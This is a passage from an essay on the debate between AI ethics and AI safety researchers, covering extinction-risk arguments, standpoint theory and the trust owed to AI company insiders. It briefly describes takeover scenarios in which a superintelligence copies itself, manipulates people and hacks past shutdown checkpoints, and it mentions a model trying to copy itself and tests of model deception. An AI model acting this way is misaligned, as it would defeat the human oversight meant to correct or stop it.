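AI ethics researchers and their allies also have arguments against prioritising extinction risk, and explaining their psychology doesn't answer those arguments. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two that are separate from the distraction argument.

According to the "argument from human frailty", AI could cause an existential catastrophe only through human failings such as recklessness, greed or poor regulation. Correcting those failings would prevent the catastrophe, and we already have other good reasons to correct them. On this view, there is little need to spend much on studying a takeover by superintelligent machines.

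Swoboda and colleagues object that researchers may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also consider a case where many research teams each act sensibly but their combined discoveries are dangerous. A defender could call the lack of coordination a human failing too, but if every possible accident counts as one, "correct human failings" is no longer useful advice. This is a good reply to the claim that takeover needs no special study, but it doesn't weaken the case for better regulation.

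According to the "checkpoints" argument, people will have several chances to stop a dangerous machine. They can choose not to build it, keep it away from weapons, refuse to automate the whole economy, or switch it off. Blake Richards and colleagues add that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and computer chips, so it would have a reason to keep them alive.

Swoboda and colleagues think most of these chances would disappear once a superintelligence existed, because it could copy itself, manipulate people and hack into whatever it needed. This reply assumes a machine with almost unlimited abilities, which is part of what critics doubt. Their reply about the earlier chance, not building the machine, is stronger. Holding back would work only if people recognised the danger in time and every developer cooperated, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023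 letter requested. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can stop at a checkpoint, but also that it achieves little by stopping alone.

### A preference for harms on record

Another informal complaint is that AI ethics researchers take a danger seriously only after it has hurt someone. Häggström describes speakers who open their talks by joking that Terminator-style scenarios are out of scope. He suspects that repeating the joke eventually convinces them that AI safety is silly. He adds that a prediction isn't wrong just because it resembles science fiction, since the 1969 moon landing would have sounded like science fiction to people in 1920.

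There is no evidence that the jokes have this effect, but the preference for recorded harms is real. Silva and Oduro found that 78% of ethics papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 11% of safety papers. A researcher who studies only recorded harms will have nothing to report about a disaster that has never happened, whether it is impossible or only a few years away. That researcher's silence is therefore no evidence that the disaster won't happen.

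The same test reveals a blind spot in AI safety. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, which researchers can calculate without asking anyone how a system affected them. A benchmark that tests whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon won't detect that a welfare office uses the chatbot to turn people away. Safety researchers' silence about such harms is therefore not evidence that the harms are rare.

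Neither preference discredits the work it produces, such as a well-documented case of discrimination or a careful test of whether a model deceives its users. The charge of bias applies only to people who assume a risk isn't real because their own methods can't detect it.

### Reluctance to credit rapid progress

In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans accuses left-wing intellectuals of dismissing AI as "autocomplete". His target is broader than the AI ethics community, but he traces the idea to one of its best-known papers. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, Gebru and two colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", which string together likely words without understanding them.

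Bender argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn what the language means. No improvement in performance could refute this claim, so it is useless for forecasting performance. She could be right about meaning even if a model that understands nothing can design a virus. It is a mistake to infer from her argument that AI will stay weak, and Kagan-Kans thinks many of the people who repeat the argument have made that mistake.

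Kagan-Kans also offers a causal explanation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, told him that researchers who expect rapid progress have disproportionately moved to industry, where they can get enough computing power. Academics are therefore more sceptical on average, and people who listen only to academics hear mostly sceptics. This is plausible, but Kagan-Kans acknowledges that the same sorting would make people in industry too optimistic. He also concedes that the left has fair reasons for suspicion, since the technology industry had recently spent years promoting cryptocurrencies.

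This charge, unlike the one about political identity, can be checked against events. Kagan-Kans quotes the magazine *n+1*, which predicted in autumn 2025 that AI's improvement would stall. More capable models appeared within weeks, and METR's time horizons have kept growing rapidly. The view that language models don't work is now "simply untenable", as the Philosophical Salon says. Mounk argues in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* that slow economic effects are a poor guide to AI's ability, because organisations take time to adopt new technology.

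Some of the replies also explain a view by the social position of the people who hold it. Brian Merchant's *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* introduces Transformer as an "effective altruist" newsletter. That label is relevant to the newsletter's outlook but not to how capable AI is. A hostile response in Aftermath makes the better point that left-wing people who dislike generative AI may love high-speed trains and mRNA vaccines, so opposing one technology doesn't mean refusing to believe in progress. Bracy writes as a progressive in *The Critics are Right* and accepts much of Kagan-Kans's criticism.

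Some critics of AI have taken the evidence into account. A writer at Cybernetic Forests has stopped using the "stochastic parrot" description for AI agents. Bender (2026) still objects to the term "AI" in her encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence*, where she says it began as a marketing label that grouped unrelated problems to attract funding. Someone who agrees with her can accept every test result and still prefer to judge each system by its effects on people.

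This is the best-supported charge against the AI ethics community. It seriously weakens any dismissal of catastrophe that relies on AI being incompetent or about to stall. The community's concern about present harms still stands, and it becomes more urgent if AI works, because a government with excellent facial recognition can follow far more people than one whose software keeps failing.

### Who is well placed to know?

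All these charges treat social position as a source of error. Standpoint theory holds that some positions can also give people better knowledge of certain matters. The political theorist Nancy Hartsock developed an influential version in *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983). She started from Marx's idea that workers could understand capitalism in ways capitalists could not. She argued that women's work, both at home and for wages, could similarly reveal social relations that men could not see from their position.

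In Hartsock's account, people achieve a standpoint by analysing their situation and struggling to change it, so women do not have this knowledge automatically. Suppose software wrongly stops a woman's welfare payments. She knows that nobody answers the appeals line, which the software's designers may not know, but she might blame a careless clerk for the error. If she and other claimants compare their letters and find that the same rule stopped all their payments, they are closer to a standpoint.

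In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1992), the philosopher Sandra Harding recommended that research start from the lives of marginalised people, because this can expose assumptions that everyone in a uniform research community shares. She called the result "strong objectivity", and thought that privileged researchers could achieve it too. Alison Wylie, in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), rejected the ideas that all members of a group think alike and that oppressed people automatically know better. Whether a standpoint helps with a particular question has to be investigated case by case.

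This is a good argument for giving extra weight to what people subject to deployed AI say, especially about how systems fail and whether appeals work. It supports the AI ethics community's priorities to the extent that researchers learn from those people, since working in the field doesn't by itself give researchers the same knowledge.

The argument is much weaker for harms that nobody has experienced. No one has lived through an AI takeover, so no group can have achieved a standpoint on it. Being wrongly denied welfare doesn't help anyone estimate whether future machines will develop dangerous goals, but it may help them predict whether officials would listen to early warnings. How well society would respond was one of the main disagreements in the 2023 debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI.

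Experience can also change what people count as a catastrophe. Silva and Oduro draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats the well-being of a white elite as the well-being of all humanity. They argue that anti-Blackness, which served to justify slavery and colonialism, is already catastrophic. Someone who accepts this can still think extinction would be worse, but can no longer treat catastrophe as only a future event.

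Like the welfare claimant, employees of AI companies may see failures that outsiders miss, because they work with unreleased models. But while the claimant has every reason to notice the software's faults, employees who own shares in the company have a financial reason to overlook them.

How much to trust employees therefore depends on what they claim. An engineer who reports that a model tried to copy itself is describing something her access let her see, and others can check the claim if the company releases the records. An engineer who says her employer should build superintelligence first, because its rivals are less careful, is making a judgement that her salary may influence. Statements against her own interest deserve more weight. Hinton left Google mainly so he could criticise the company freely, according to Swoboda and colleagues. They also cite a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers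 accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks. If companies can silence the employees who are most worried, outsiders will hear mainly from those whose views suit the company, and will have no way to tell how many others disagree.
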